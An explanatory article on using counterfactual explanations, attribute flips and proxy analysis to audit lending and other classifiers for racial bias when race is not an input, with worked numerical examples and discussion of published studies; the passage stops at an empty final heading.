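# Using counterfactual explanations to audit a classifier for racial bias when race is not an input

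## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what is audited when race is not an input?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how a person's details would have had to differ for an automated decision about them to come out differently. Researchers proposed it in 2017 to help people understand a refusal, contest it or get a better result next time. Auditors can also use it to investigate whether a decision system treats racial groups differently, although those researchers had doubts about this use. The audit is harder when the system has no record of anyone's race, because the auditor cannot directly check what the system does with it.

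A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A lender's classifier, for example, sorts applicants into approved and rejected. Its inputs are facts about each applicant, such as income, length of credit history and the ratio of debt to income, and x stands for the whole list. The lender uses records of past loans to fit a formula f that turns x into a single number, the score f(x). The lender then approves everyone whose score reaches a chosen threshold and rejects everyone else. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a study of credit decisions, sets up the lending problem in this way. The formula might be a short weighted sum or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers (weights), but in both cases the applicant sees only whether the loan was approved.

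### The smallest change that gets a different answer

The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and explains that the applicant would have got it with an income of £45,000. Anyone who can run the classifier can check that claim by changing the income, leaving the other inputs alone, and running it again. The check requires no knowledge of how the classifier works inside, which was much of the attraction. Even the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained for a demonstration had 941 weights, and a list of them would not help a rejected applicant.

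Wachter and colleagues' general definition has the same form as the example. The score came out as it did because certain inputs had certain values, and if those inputs had been different, with everything else constant, the score would have been some other stated value. Because everything else is held constant, the explanation describes the classifier and only loosely the applicant's life. In reality, a £15,000 rise may come with a new job, and a lender that counts years with the current employer might mark the applicant down for that. They acknowledged this limitation. Their method treats the inputs as independent, and they thought it unreasonable to expect a lender to build an accurate causal model and then explain it to the public.

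Many such statements are true of any one rejection. An income of £1 million would presumably have got the loan too. The informative ones change as little as possible, and the nearest counterfactual is the one that changes least. To find it, a computer looks for an altered list of inputs x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the applicant's actual list of inputs, and x′ is an altered list. The model gives x′ the score f(x′), and y′ is the target score, one good enough for approval. The squared term measures how far f(x′) is from y′, and the distance function d(x, x′) measures how far x′ is from the applicant's actual inputs. The two terms conflict because leaving the inputs unchanged keeps the distance at zero but leaves the application rejected. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the squared term gets. The search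 starts with a modest λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats until the decision changes.

A toy example shows the role of λ. Suppose a lender looks only at income and calculates the score by dividing income by £15,000, with a threshold of 3. An applicant on £30,000 scores 2. If the distance is the squared difference, the search minimises λ(x′ − 3)² + (x′ − 2)², and the minimum is at x′ = 2 + λ/(λ + 1). When λ is 1, the result is an income of £37,500, which the lender would still reject. Raising λ to 9 gives £43,500, and raising it to 99 gives £44,850. The result approaches £45,000 but never reaches it, so whoever runs the search must either accept a score just below the threshold or set the target slightly above it. With a target of 3.01, the decision flips when λ reaches 100.

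Computers are good at this search because it is almost the same task as training the classifier. Training adjusts the weights while the applicants' data stay fixed, whereas the search for a counterfactual adjusts one applicant's data and leaves the weights alone. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the classifier could do the search about equally well.

The search can, however, stop at an answer that is better than any nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore started each search from several random points and kept the best result. They suggested offering the other results too, since an applicant might find it easier to pay off a debt than to raise their income by half. Having several explanations can both help and complicate an audit. One rejected application can yield several true explanations that mention quite different inputs, and the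 choice of distance function determines which counts as nearest.

### Two questions that share a word

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), published in the same year as the loan example, uses the word "counterfactual" in a different sense. Chris Russell co-wrote both papers, so the two senses did not arise because researchers were unaware of each other's work. Under the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a classifier is unfair to a person if its decision would have differed had that person belonged to another racial group.

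In the loan example, we start with the desired decision and search for changes to the inputs that would produce it, whereas in counterfactual fairness we start with a change of race and work out what the decision would be.

The difference affects what an auditor can conclude from a result. Almost every classifier approves somebody, so almost every rejection has a counterfactual explanation, and an auditor who finds one has not yet learned anything about bias. If a decision changes when only the person's race and whatever follows from it change, that is itself evidence of bias. This is much harder to establish, because someone must first work out what the applicant's file would have looked like if their race had been different. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this question has no answer until someone chooses which imagined worlds to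 consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. Kusner and colleagues made that choice with a causal model, a set of equations for what influences what, but other researchers dispute whether that is the right method.

Most work on counterfactual explanations has been about recourse, meaning what a person could do to get a different outcome. Popoola and Sheppard distinguish it from fairness auditing for that reason. Wachter and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how their explanations could serve fairness, and expected large-scale statistics to be better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias. So a racial audit based on counterfactual explanations needs to justify using them, and probably also needs statistics over many applicants.

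### Leaving race out

Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A simple precaution is to leave race out of the classifier's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Kusner and colleagues define this as the condition that the decision process makes no explicit use of any protected attribute. When race is the protected attribute, any classifier that doesn't take it as an input meets this condition, whatever else it does. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls the condition generally insufficient, because other inputs can be proxies, correlated with race closely enough for decisions to depend on race through them.

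The law has long distinguished the two situations. Under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic such as race, which includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts one group, and the person complaining, at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

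The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) describe a training company that always holds its selection exercises on Saturdays, so an observant Jewish engineer decides not to apply. Although the timetable doesn't mention religion, the company is discriminating indirectly unless it can justify the timetable. At first sight, a credit formula that doesn't include race is much more like that timetable than like a lender who rejects people because of their colour.

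The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that disparate treatment covers both decisions explicitly based on a protected attribute and intentional discrimination, and people often say that fairness through unawareness avoids it. Disparate impact corresponds to indirect discrimination, and its standing in American lending law changed in 2026. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's web page *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau issued a final rule on 22 April that removed the "effects test" and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives 21 July as the effective date.

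The matter is not settled. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the bureau's changes on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, also keep strict rules of their own, as American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* noted when the rule came out. The legal consequences of finding a racial gap in a race-blind classifier can therefore be quite different depending on where the lender operates, even though the gap is measured the same way everywhere.

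### Measuring a gap between groups

Two measures are common in this field. Demographic parity holds when the lender approves the same share of applicants in each racial group, and the demographic parity difference is one group's approval rate minus the other's. The idea goes back at least to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which calls it statistical parity. The equal opportunity difference is also one group's approval rate minus the other's, but it counts only applicants who would repay.

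A lender can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows why by splitting a group's approval rate into two parts:

approval rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Here π is the share of the group that would repay. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of those people whom the lender approves. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of the rest of the group whom the lender approves.

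Suppose 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 would repay, and in both groups the lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. The equal opportunity difference is zero. The overall approval rates are 76% and 55%, a demographic parity difference of 21 percentage points, all of which comes from the unequal repayment rates.

Now suppose the lender approves 70% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in group 0, and 90% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in group 1. Both groups have a 60% approval rate, so demographic parity holds exactly, but a creditworthy applicant in group 0 is markedly less likely to be approved than one in group 1.

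The equal opportunity difference compares people who deserve the loan, which may make it the better measure for a lender, but it is hard to calculate because a lender learns whether someone repays only after lending to them. Popoola and Sheppard regard this gap in the records as common to all financial modelling. Demographic parity does not depend on repayment records, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives this as a reason for its prominence in areas such as employment and credit, where reliable outcome data are hard to get. However, a difference in approval rates could come from a biased formula or from a real difference in repayment (which may have unjust causes of its own), and the approval rates alone cannot show which.

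Neither measure identifies the inputs behind a gap, and neither would detect a lender that reaches equal results for different reasons in each group. Popoola and Sheppard describe two applicants with nearly identical finances and different protected groups. Both get their loans, so the approval rates show no disparity, but credit score and income drive one approval while employment history and collateral drive the other. Counterfactual explanations might add to the statistics by showing how particular inputs affect particular people.

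### What the auditor has to work with

The auditor of a race-blind lender has the classifier, or at least permission to submit applications to it and see the decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) builds an audit of recruitment software using only this kind of query access. The auditor also has a record of each applicant's race, if anyone has kept one, which the classifier does not use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise keeps the protected attribute out of the model's inputs, and tests for statistical relations between that attribute and the inputs.

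Whether a lender may hold such a record depends partly on the law. According to the CFPB's summary, US credit rules limit the collection of some protected information but require lenders to collect some for monitoring.

The most direct test for racial bias is an attribute flip, which changes an applicant's recorded race, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the decision changes. This test is useless when race is not an input, because the decision cannot change. A lender could truthfully report that flipping race altered none of a million decisions, however badly the formula treated one group.

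A search for the nearest counterfactual cannot return the explanation that a white applicant would have got the loan, because race is in neither the list of inputs x nor the altered list x′. It will return changes such as a higher income, a longer credit history or perhaps a different postcode. The auditor must then use race records, kept separately from the inputs, to work out whether such changes effectively require the applicant to look like a member of another group, and whether the lender requires more of some groups than of others.

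## How can a classifier depend on race without being given it?

A classifier that never receives race can still depend on it through any input that both correlates with race and influences the score. If the formula gives an input a weight of zero, that input can't affect the score, however closely it correlates with race. An input that affects the score but is unrelated to race has the same effect, on average, for every racial group.

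Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared earlier researchers' definitions and found two elements in several of them: "capacity", meaning how accurately a proxy could recreate the protected attribute, and "use". Capacity alone is weak grounds for an accusation, because an auditor could find some in a great many inputs by trying many measures. Proxy discrimination is, roughly, the unjustified dependence of decisions on a protected attribute through a proxy, so it generally requires use as well. Tschantz concluded that no single definition is clearly right and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns.

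### A lender with one proxy

Suppose a lender calculates its score like this:

score = 0.3 × income − 0.6 × N

Income is measured in standard deviations above or below the average. N is 1 for applicants who live in one category of neighbourhood and 0 for everyone else. The applicants are 10% Black and 90% white. At every income level, N is 1 for 60% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants.

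Among applicants with equal incomes, the neighbourhood term lowers Black applicants' scores by an average of 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36, and white applicants' scores by an average of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Black applicants therefore score 0.33 lower on average, and would need an income 1.1 standard deviations higher to make up the difference. An individual applicant of either race loses 0.6 if they live in the neighbourhood and nothing if they live elsewhere.

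The share of all applicants with N = 1 is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%, and 57% of those (6 out of 10.5) are Black. N is a fairly poor guide to any one person's race, since 43% of applicants with N = 1 are white and 40% of Black applicants live elsewhere, but it still produces a large gap between the groups.

The lender could have set the weight of −0.6 without anyone thinking about race. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that if race affected past outcomes and the analyst leaves it out of a regression, part of its effect moves into the weights of the inputs that correlate with it. Suppose the lender fits its formula to old scores from loan officers who marked every Black applicant down by 1.14 and ignored neighbourhoods. If incomes are also the same in both groups, the regression gives N a weight of −0.6, because 57% of people in the neighbourhoods N marks are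 Black, compared with 4.5% of people elsewhere. When the analyst adds race back in, the weight on N drops to zero. Such a shift is direct evidence that an input is acting as a proxy, but finding it requires the training data and a record of race.

### Association and influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) formalized the two conditions in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*. They look for proxies among the steps of the classifier's program as well as its inputs. In their examples, one bank lends to people in mostly white postcodes, while another lends to people in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black one. Postcode predicts race equally well at both banks, but only the first bank's program contains a step that effectively sorts applicants by race.

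To separate the two cases, Datta and colleagues call a step a perfect proxy only if its result determines race and race determines its result. The second bank's rule fails this test because an applicant's race does not determine whether they live in an approved postcode. If prediction in one direction were enough, most machine-learned models would contain a proxy, since race is usually predictable from a long enough list of inputs.

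Real proxies are imperfect, so the practical definition measures the strength of the association between a step's result X and the protected attribute Z:

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X\mid Z) + H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For the lender's N and race, it is about 0.16.

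Influence is the probability that the decision changes when we replace an applicant's result for that step with that of another applicant drawn at random. In the lender example, influence cannot exceed 0.19, because two random applicants differ in N only 19% of the time. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some step has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a given proxy use is wrong, and count only inappropriate proxy use as proxy discrimination. For instance, a lender might be able to justify using employment status even if it correlates with race.

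A third bank in their paper hides its racial sorting. It sorts applicants by postcode as a stand-in for race, but also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. Offers then no longer correlate with race, so comparing offer rates does not reveal the sorting, even though it still affects who gets an offer. Detecting the sorting step requires the program's code, so an auditor who can only submit applications and read the decisions cannot apply the definition directly. This limits audits based on counterfactual explanations.

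### When is it enough to leave the proxy out?

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define the problem by asking what would happen if someone intervened to change the proxy. They write do(P = p) for setting the proxy P to the value p, while everything that P does not affect stays as it was. A score R shows no proxy discrimination based on P if, for every pair of values p and p′,

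$$\mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P=p)) = \mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P=p'))$$

The intervention imagines moving the same people into or out of the neighbourhood. This differs from comparing residents with non-residents, who also differ in race and in whatever else race affects. The lender's formula fails the test because moving in lowers an applicant's score by at least 0.6 unless it also raises their income.

Kilbertus and colleagues proved that leaving the proxy out is enough if it has no direct or indirect causal effect on any of the remaining inputs. If living in the neighbourhood doesn't affect people's incomes, the lender can solve the problem, in this sense, by deleting N.

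Now suppose that living there lowers income by half a standard deviation, perhaps because good jobs are far away. With N deleted the score is 0.3 × income, and moving someone into the neighbourhood still costs them 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The lender can cancel this only by putting N back with the opposite sign:

score = 0.3 × income + 0.15 × N

In general, if the proxy changes an input by β and that input has a weight of λ, the proxy needs a weight of −λβ. The lender has to know the neighbourhood to remove its effect. The two definitions can conflict here. N still correlates with race and influences the score, so a strict enough version of the test from Datta and colleagues would flag the term that makes the correction.

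The causal definition has two drawbacks for an auditor. It needs a correct account of what causes what, which is often unavailable, and it covers only the proxies that somebody has named. For example, race might affect income through discrimination by employers. If nobody had named income as a proxy, a lender could pass the test even though that effect changed its scores. Kilbertus and colleagues pair this definition with a stricter criterion, which treats every causal path from race to the score as suspect unless it passes through something people accept as a legitimate reason.

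### Proxies made of many inputs

A proxy can be a combination of inputs. Imagine 25 inputs that each average 0.4 standard deviations lower among Black applicants and are otherwise unrelated to each other. If 10% of applicants are Black, each input has a correlation of only 0.12 with race, which a reviewer might well accept. The sum of the inputs has a correlation of 0.51 with race, almost as high as the 0.54 between race and the lender's N.

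A proxy for race can be harder to spot when it is a combination of inputs. Tschantz mentions two inputs whose product matches the protected attribute perfectly. If each input is +1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half, neither correlates with the attribute on its own, so checking inputs one at a time misses the proxy.

In 2017 Datta and colleagues acknowledged that their search could miss many weak proxies acting together. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) gives a partial solution for models that are weighted sums. Its method considers every combination that can be made by taking some fraction of each term in the sum. Among the combinations that correlate strongly enough with race, it looks for the one with the most influence on the model's output.

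They tested it on a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities, using census data from 1990 and crime data from 1995. They first removed the inputs that measured race directly, which left 90. They measured association with race as the squared correlation with the difference between a community's Black and white population shares. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73, while a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. That combination had about a third as much variance as the model's output. The predicted crime rate was also more strongly associated with race than the actual rate was, at 0.65 compared with 0.48. These figures describe communities, so they don't show how well a combination of inputs would track the race of individual loan applicants.

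Simple correlations can also miss an input that reveals group membership only within a narrow range of values. Sharma (2026) simulated such an input in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. The group made up 20% of the sample but 86% of the people in one of ten bands of values, yet the input's overall correlation with membership was 0.02. A flexible classifier could learn to treat people in that band differently. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, therefore tests each input by its most revealing band.

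### Deleting every correlated input

Removing proxies is a popular remedy, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes, and sometimes it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) suggests comparing accuracy with and without each suspect input, and dropping any input that makes no difference.

Many inputs that correlate with race also help predict what the lender wants to predict. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses an argument by the information scientist Solon Barocas and the attorney Andrew Selbst that relevant criteria can also reliably indicate group membership. Deleting such criteria makes the decisions less accurate for everyone.

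Removing a single proxy for race may make a model only slightly worse at predicting. In a model that used 2018 Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, Sharma found that education was a proxy for the census category "some other race alone". Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. (The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner.) Removing more inputs would probably lower it further. Sharma's alternative is to adjust the input so that it reveals less about race, and one version kept between 51% and 89% of what education had contributed. However, this method adjusts inputs individually, so it doesn't remove proxies formed by combinations of inputs.

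Someone also has to decide how strong a correlate must be before it is removed. Sharma divides how common a value is inside the group by how common it is outside. For N = 1, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. Sharma's illustrations use cut-offs of 19 and 3, so the lender would keep N under the first and remove it under the second.

Deleting a proxy may not remove the model's dependence on race, even if the lender accepts lower accuracy. The remaining inputs can together form a new proxy, or carry the causal effects of the deleted one. When Yeom and colleagues treated any one input in the crime model as justified, the others still formed proxies nearly as strong. Deletion might even widen a gap between groups. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), a theoretical study of people with biased beliefs who receive machine predictions, argues that excluding close proxies can hurt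 efforts to reduce disparities, because the predictions become less informative about true differences between groups.

### Proxies in one person's decision

All these methods look for proxies across a population, whereas Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for them in the reasons for a single decision. They use abductive explanations, which are roughly the reverse of counterfactual ones. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision that person got, whatever the rest of their file contains.

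Their definition of a proxy relies on background knowledge, a list of constraints that all real people satisfy. An input is a proxy if, in some context, its value and the background knowledge together determine the protected attribute, but the context and background knowledge alone do not. The context must not mention the input or the protected attribute, and at least one real person must fit the whole description.

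In an example from a German credit dataset, the protected attribute is gender. The classifier rates a man named Yahya a good risk, and the explanation includes his age, savings, loan duration, marital status (single) and reason for borrowing (a car), but not his gender. But the dataset contains no single women borrowing for a car, so the explanation can apply only to men, and Sonna and Grastien count this explanation as a factor of proxy discrimination. They define a decision as biased if every minimal explanation for it either includes the protected attribute or can apply to only one group.

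They conclude that the decision was fair, because a matching explanation they construct for women, with the same age, savings and loan duration but a different marital status, leads to the same good rating. So a decision can involve proxy discrimination and still be fair, if the classifier gives the same rating for an equivalent set of facts from the other group.

This is a proof of concept on simplified yes-or-no data, and it does not measure how often such cases occur. The definition is also strict enough that the lender's N would not count as a proxy by itself, because 43% of residents are white and so N = 1 never establishes anyone's race. Background knowledge learned from a dataset can also be wrong about the world. For example, single women do borrow money for cars, even if none appear in these records. This seems a particular risk for small racial groups, because many ordinary combinations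 of characteristics may be missing from their data.

### A health-care algorithm that excluded race

The best-known case of a deployed system is a commercial algorithm that selects American patients for programmes offering extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year in the United States. The algorithm takes in a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but specifically excludes race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if the algorithm gave them a risk score above the 97th percentile.

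The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using records from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the selection threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

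The cause was that the algorithm predicts medical costs. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and used the next year's costs as a proxy for need. Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, a gap that Obermeyer and colleagues link to barriers to getting care and to patients' interactions with the health system. The algorithm's cost predictions were roughly unbiased by race. At the median risk score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

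Cost here is a proxy target, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one people care about. The lender's N is a proxy input, which stands in for race. A system can have both problems, and this algorithm did take past costs as an input, but removing inputs does not fix a bad target. Obermeyer and colleagues showed the target's effect by training new models in the same way, without race, to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

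## What does changing race in a counterfactual reveal?

The simplest case is a classifier that does receive race as an input. An auditor can use an attribute flip, which changes only race, or search for the nearest counterfactual, which is the smallest change that alters the decision and may or may not include race. The two tests can identify different people.

### The flip and the search

In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) score a classifier by the fraction of all possible applicants for whom changing race alone changes the decision. Their program, Themis, generates random applicants, tries each one with every possible race, and stops when the margin of error is small enough. If the true score were 13%, about 4,300 generated applicants would be enough to estimate it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The test needs no repayment data because it compares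 the classifier's decisions only with each other. When they ran Themis on 20 pieces of decision software, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination, they found that those designs often failed to prevent it, in the worst case for 98% of one part of the input space.

Changing an applicant's race in a counterfactual can also reveal unequal treatment that doesn't show up in approval rates. In one example, a lender approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of another group with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but many applicants would get a different decision if their race changed.

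To see how the flip and the search can disagree, suppose a lender calculates its score like this:

score = 0.3 × income − 0.15 × B

Income is again measured in standard deviations from the average, and B is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones. The lender approves any score of zero or more, so white applicants need at least an average income and Black applicants need half a standard deviation more. Suppose the distance function counts a change of race as equal to a change of 0.4 standard deviations in income.

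The lender rejects a Black applicant with an income of 0.3, and changing only the applicant's race reverses the decision. Raising the income to 0.5 also reverses it. The income change counts as a distance of 0.2 and the race change as 0.4, so the nearest counterfactual changes income, and the explanation doesn't mention race.

For a Black applicant with an income of −0.4, flipping race makes no difference, since the lender would also reject a white applicant with that income. The nearest counterfactual is a white applicant with an average income, at a distance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, whereas raising income alone would require a change of 0.9. In this case, the search reveals bias that flipping race alone misses.

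If the distance function instead assigned a change of race a distance greater than 0.5, the search would never return a counterfactual that changes race, even though the formula would be just as biased.

### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues tried such a search on records of law students. They trained a neural network to predict first-year grades from three inputs: race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They described a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 941 weights. (Two such layers would need only 521 weights, and 941 is the right number for three, but nothing below depends on this.)

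Researchers often use this dataset to study fairness because its racial pattern is strong. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) reports that classifiers trained on it typically predict that any Black student will do worse than average, whatever their exam scores. For *FlipTest* (2019), Black, Yeom and Fredrikson trained another model on the same data, which gave being Black a negative weight and being white a positive one.

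Wachter and colleagues rescaled the grades so that the average was 0, and asked what would have to be different for the network to predict a 0. These changes would raise a below-average prediction and lower an above-average one.

Their first search treated race as a number that could take any value. For four students with a recorded race of 0, it returned races of −0.65, 2.02, 0.49 and 0.53, which mean nothing. They therefore ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept whichever result was nearer to the student's real record.

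The reported result differs between versions of the paper. In the November 2017 preprint, Wachter and colleagues reported that the clamped search never suggested changing race. In the version published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2018, they reported that it always changed race to "white", and that Black students would get better scores if they were white.

The preprint and the journal article show different students. All four in the preprint have a recorded race of 0. The preprint doesn't explain the coding, but in the journal article 0 means white and 1 means Black, so probably none of the four is Black. The journal article shows five students, two of them Black, and the counterfactuals change race only for those two. In both versions, the counterfactuals leave race unchanged for every student coded 0, seven in all.

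Both "never" and "always" described only a handful of examples, and which word was true depended on the examples chosen. In the preprint, Wachter and colleagues called the absence of race changes a coincidence. Three of the preprint's four students also had above-average predictions, so the search was for changes that would lower their predictions. An auditor who wants to know how a classifier treats Black applicants has to run the search on Black applicants, particularly those it rejects, and report the results separately for each group.

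### The same five students again

In 2019, Russell, one of the three researchers behind the original experiment, reran the five cases from the journal article. This time the classifier was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Students with below-average predictions counted as rejected. Russell coded race as 1 for students who identified as Black and 0 for everyone else, so "white" in the earlier results is better read as "not Black".

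Russell's program also returned more than one explanation per student. After finding the nearest counterfactual, it excluded the change it had just used and searched for another counterfactual.

| Student | Black? | Prediction | LSAT | Nearest counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues | Nearest counterfactual, Russell | Does flipping race alone change Russell's decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
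| 1 | No | Above average | 39.0 | LSAT 34.0 | LSAT 33.9 | Yes |
| 2 | No | Above average | 48.0 | LSAT 32.4 | LSAT 32.3 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Below average | 28.0 | LSAT 33.5 and white | LSAT 31.6 and not Black | No |
| 4 | Yes | Below average | 28.5 | LSAT 35.8 and white | LSAT 38.8 and not Black | No |
| 5 | No | Below average | 18.3 | LSAT 34.9 | LSAT 36.4 | No |

In Russell's model, flipping only race and finding the nearest counterfactual lead to different conclusions about race for every student except the last. Students 1 and 2 would have got a below-average prediction if they had been Black with the same exam results and grades, but their nearest counterfactuals change only the LSAT score, and race appears only among the further explanations. For students 3 and 4, the nearest counterfactual changes race, but flipping race alone would not have helped them because their LSAT scores were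 also too low.

Student 2 also gives an idea of how large the bias was. With a GPA of 3.7, a student who wasn't Black needed an LSAT score of about 32.3 for an average prediction, while a Black student with the same GPA still fell short with a score of 48. Since the model is a weighted sum, being Black lowered the prediction by at least as much as losing 15.7 LSAT points.

Even so, a single nearest counterfactual for student 2 would have shown none of this. Russell attributed the omission to the distance function, which penalised changes of race heavily because only 6% of the students in the training data were Black. Russell added that if the racial bias had been slightly weaker, the original method might never have revealed it, even for Black students.

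### What a change of race proves

According to the journal article, if the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, the classifier's treatment of that person depends on race. Race may still have mattered even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

Student 3 shows why the first half holds. The nearest counterfactual changed this student's race from Black to white and raised the LSAT score to 33.5. A record with the same score but with race left as Black would be closer to the student's real one, so the search would have returned it if the network had predicted an average grade for it. The search didn't return it, so the network must predict different grades for the two records, which differ only in race.

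This argument holds only if any change of race increases the distance and the search has found the nearest counterfactual. A search that misses it can change race unnecessarily. For student 5, the unclamped search returned a race of 0.1 and an LSAT score of 35.8, although a race of 0 and a score of 34.9 would have been nearer on both inputs. The auditor can check for this by restoring the original race in the counterfactual and rerunning the classifier, which amounts to an attribute flip on the altered record. If the decision stays the same, the change of race was unnecessary.

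A nearest counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the classifier ignores race. It gives one change that is enough to alter the decision, and there may be others slightly further away, as there were for students 1 and 2. Collecting more such explanations doesn't necessarily help. The lender whose distance function put a change of race at more than 0.5 would produce a million explanations without race in them. Changing only race for every possible applicant and checking the decisions could establish that a classifier makes no direct use of race.

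Flipping an applicant's race while keeping the same name, address and income can reveal only direct use of race. Black and colleagues object that a model can pass this test and still harm a group disproportionately through proxies.

Two Black students are enough to prove that a network uses race, but not to show how often it does so or how much harm results, which is why Wachter and colleagues preferred large-scale statistics for finding systematic bias. They were also wary of relying on intuition, citing a 2016 study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which models that mostly used inputs people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racist. Later researchers have combined counterfactual explanations with statistics by counting, across many applicants, the explanations that change only race.

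Wachter and colleagues cautioned in the journal article that dependence on race is not automatically illegal. Galhotra and colleagues likewise use their score to measure discrimination, not to judge whether it is wrong, since some software is supposed to discriminate (a program that recognises cats has to distinguish them from dogs). For a lender, an unexplained dependence on race would be a serious finding, but someone would still have to apply the relevant law to decide whether it was illegal.

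### When the lender deletes race

Once the lender removes race from the inputs, changing only an applicant's race can't change the decision, because the formula and its inputs stay the same. The auditor will therefore find no changed decisions whether or not the lender is fair.

The lender that learned from biased loan officers shows how misleading this can be. With race as an input, its formula would reproduce the officers' penalty of 1.14 exactly, and flipping race would change every applicant's score by that amount. Without race, the neighbourhood input still leaves a gap of 0.33 at equal incomes, about 70% smaller than the original penalty, but flipping race no longer changes any score.

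Researchers have made this mistake in print. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained a logistic regression on a German credit dataset and compared each test applicant with an otherwise identical applicant of the opposite gender. The decision differed for 8.8% of applicants. They then retrained the model without the inputs derived from gender, repeated the test and found no differences. They took this to indicate that "no other feature of the dataset is used as a proxy for gender". But changing gender could not have affected the second model's decisions, because none of its inputs changed. Later in the paper, they assume that length of employment is a proxy for gender in an illustrative causal graph for the same dataset.

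In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra and colleagues proved that when every possible combination of inputs is counted once, the difference in approval rates between groups can never be larger than the score from the attribute flip. If the flip finds nothing, approval rates must be equal across those combinations, but they can still differ among the lender's real applicants. Across all possible combinations, Black and white applicants live in the marked neighbourhood equally often, so the proxy has no effect on the comparison. Among the real applicants, 60% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants live there.

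Galhotra and colleagues were aware of this, and recommend measuring what they call apparent discrimination on the people a system actually deals with. Their example is a lender that ignores age but looks at income and savings, and so approves older applicants more often because they tend to have more of both. They also mention the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. It didn't consider race explicitly, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often while including every neighbourhood around them.

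### What to vary instead

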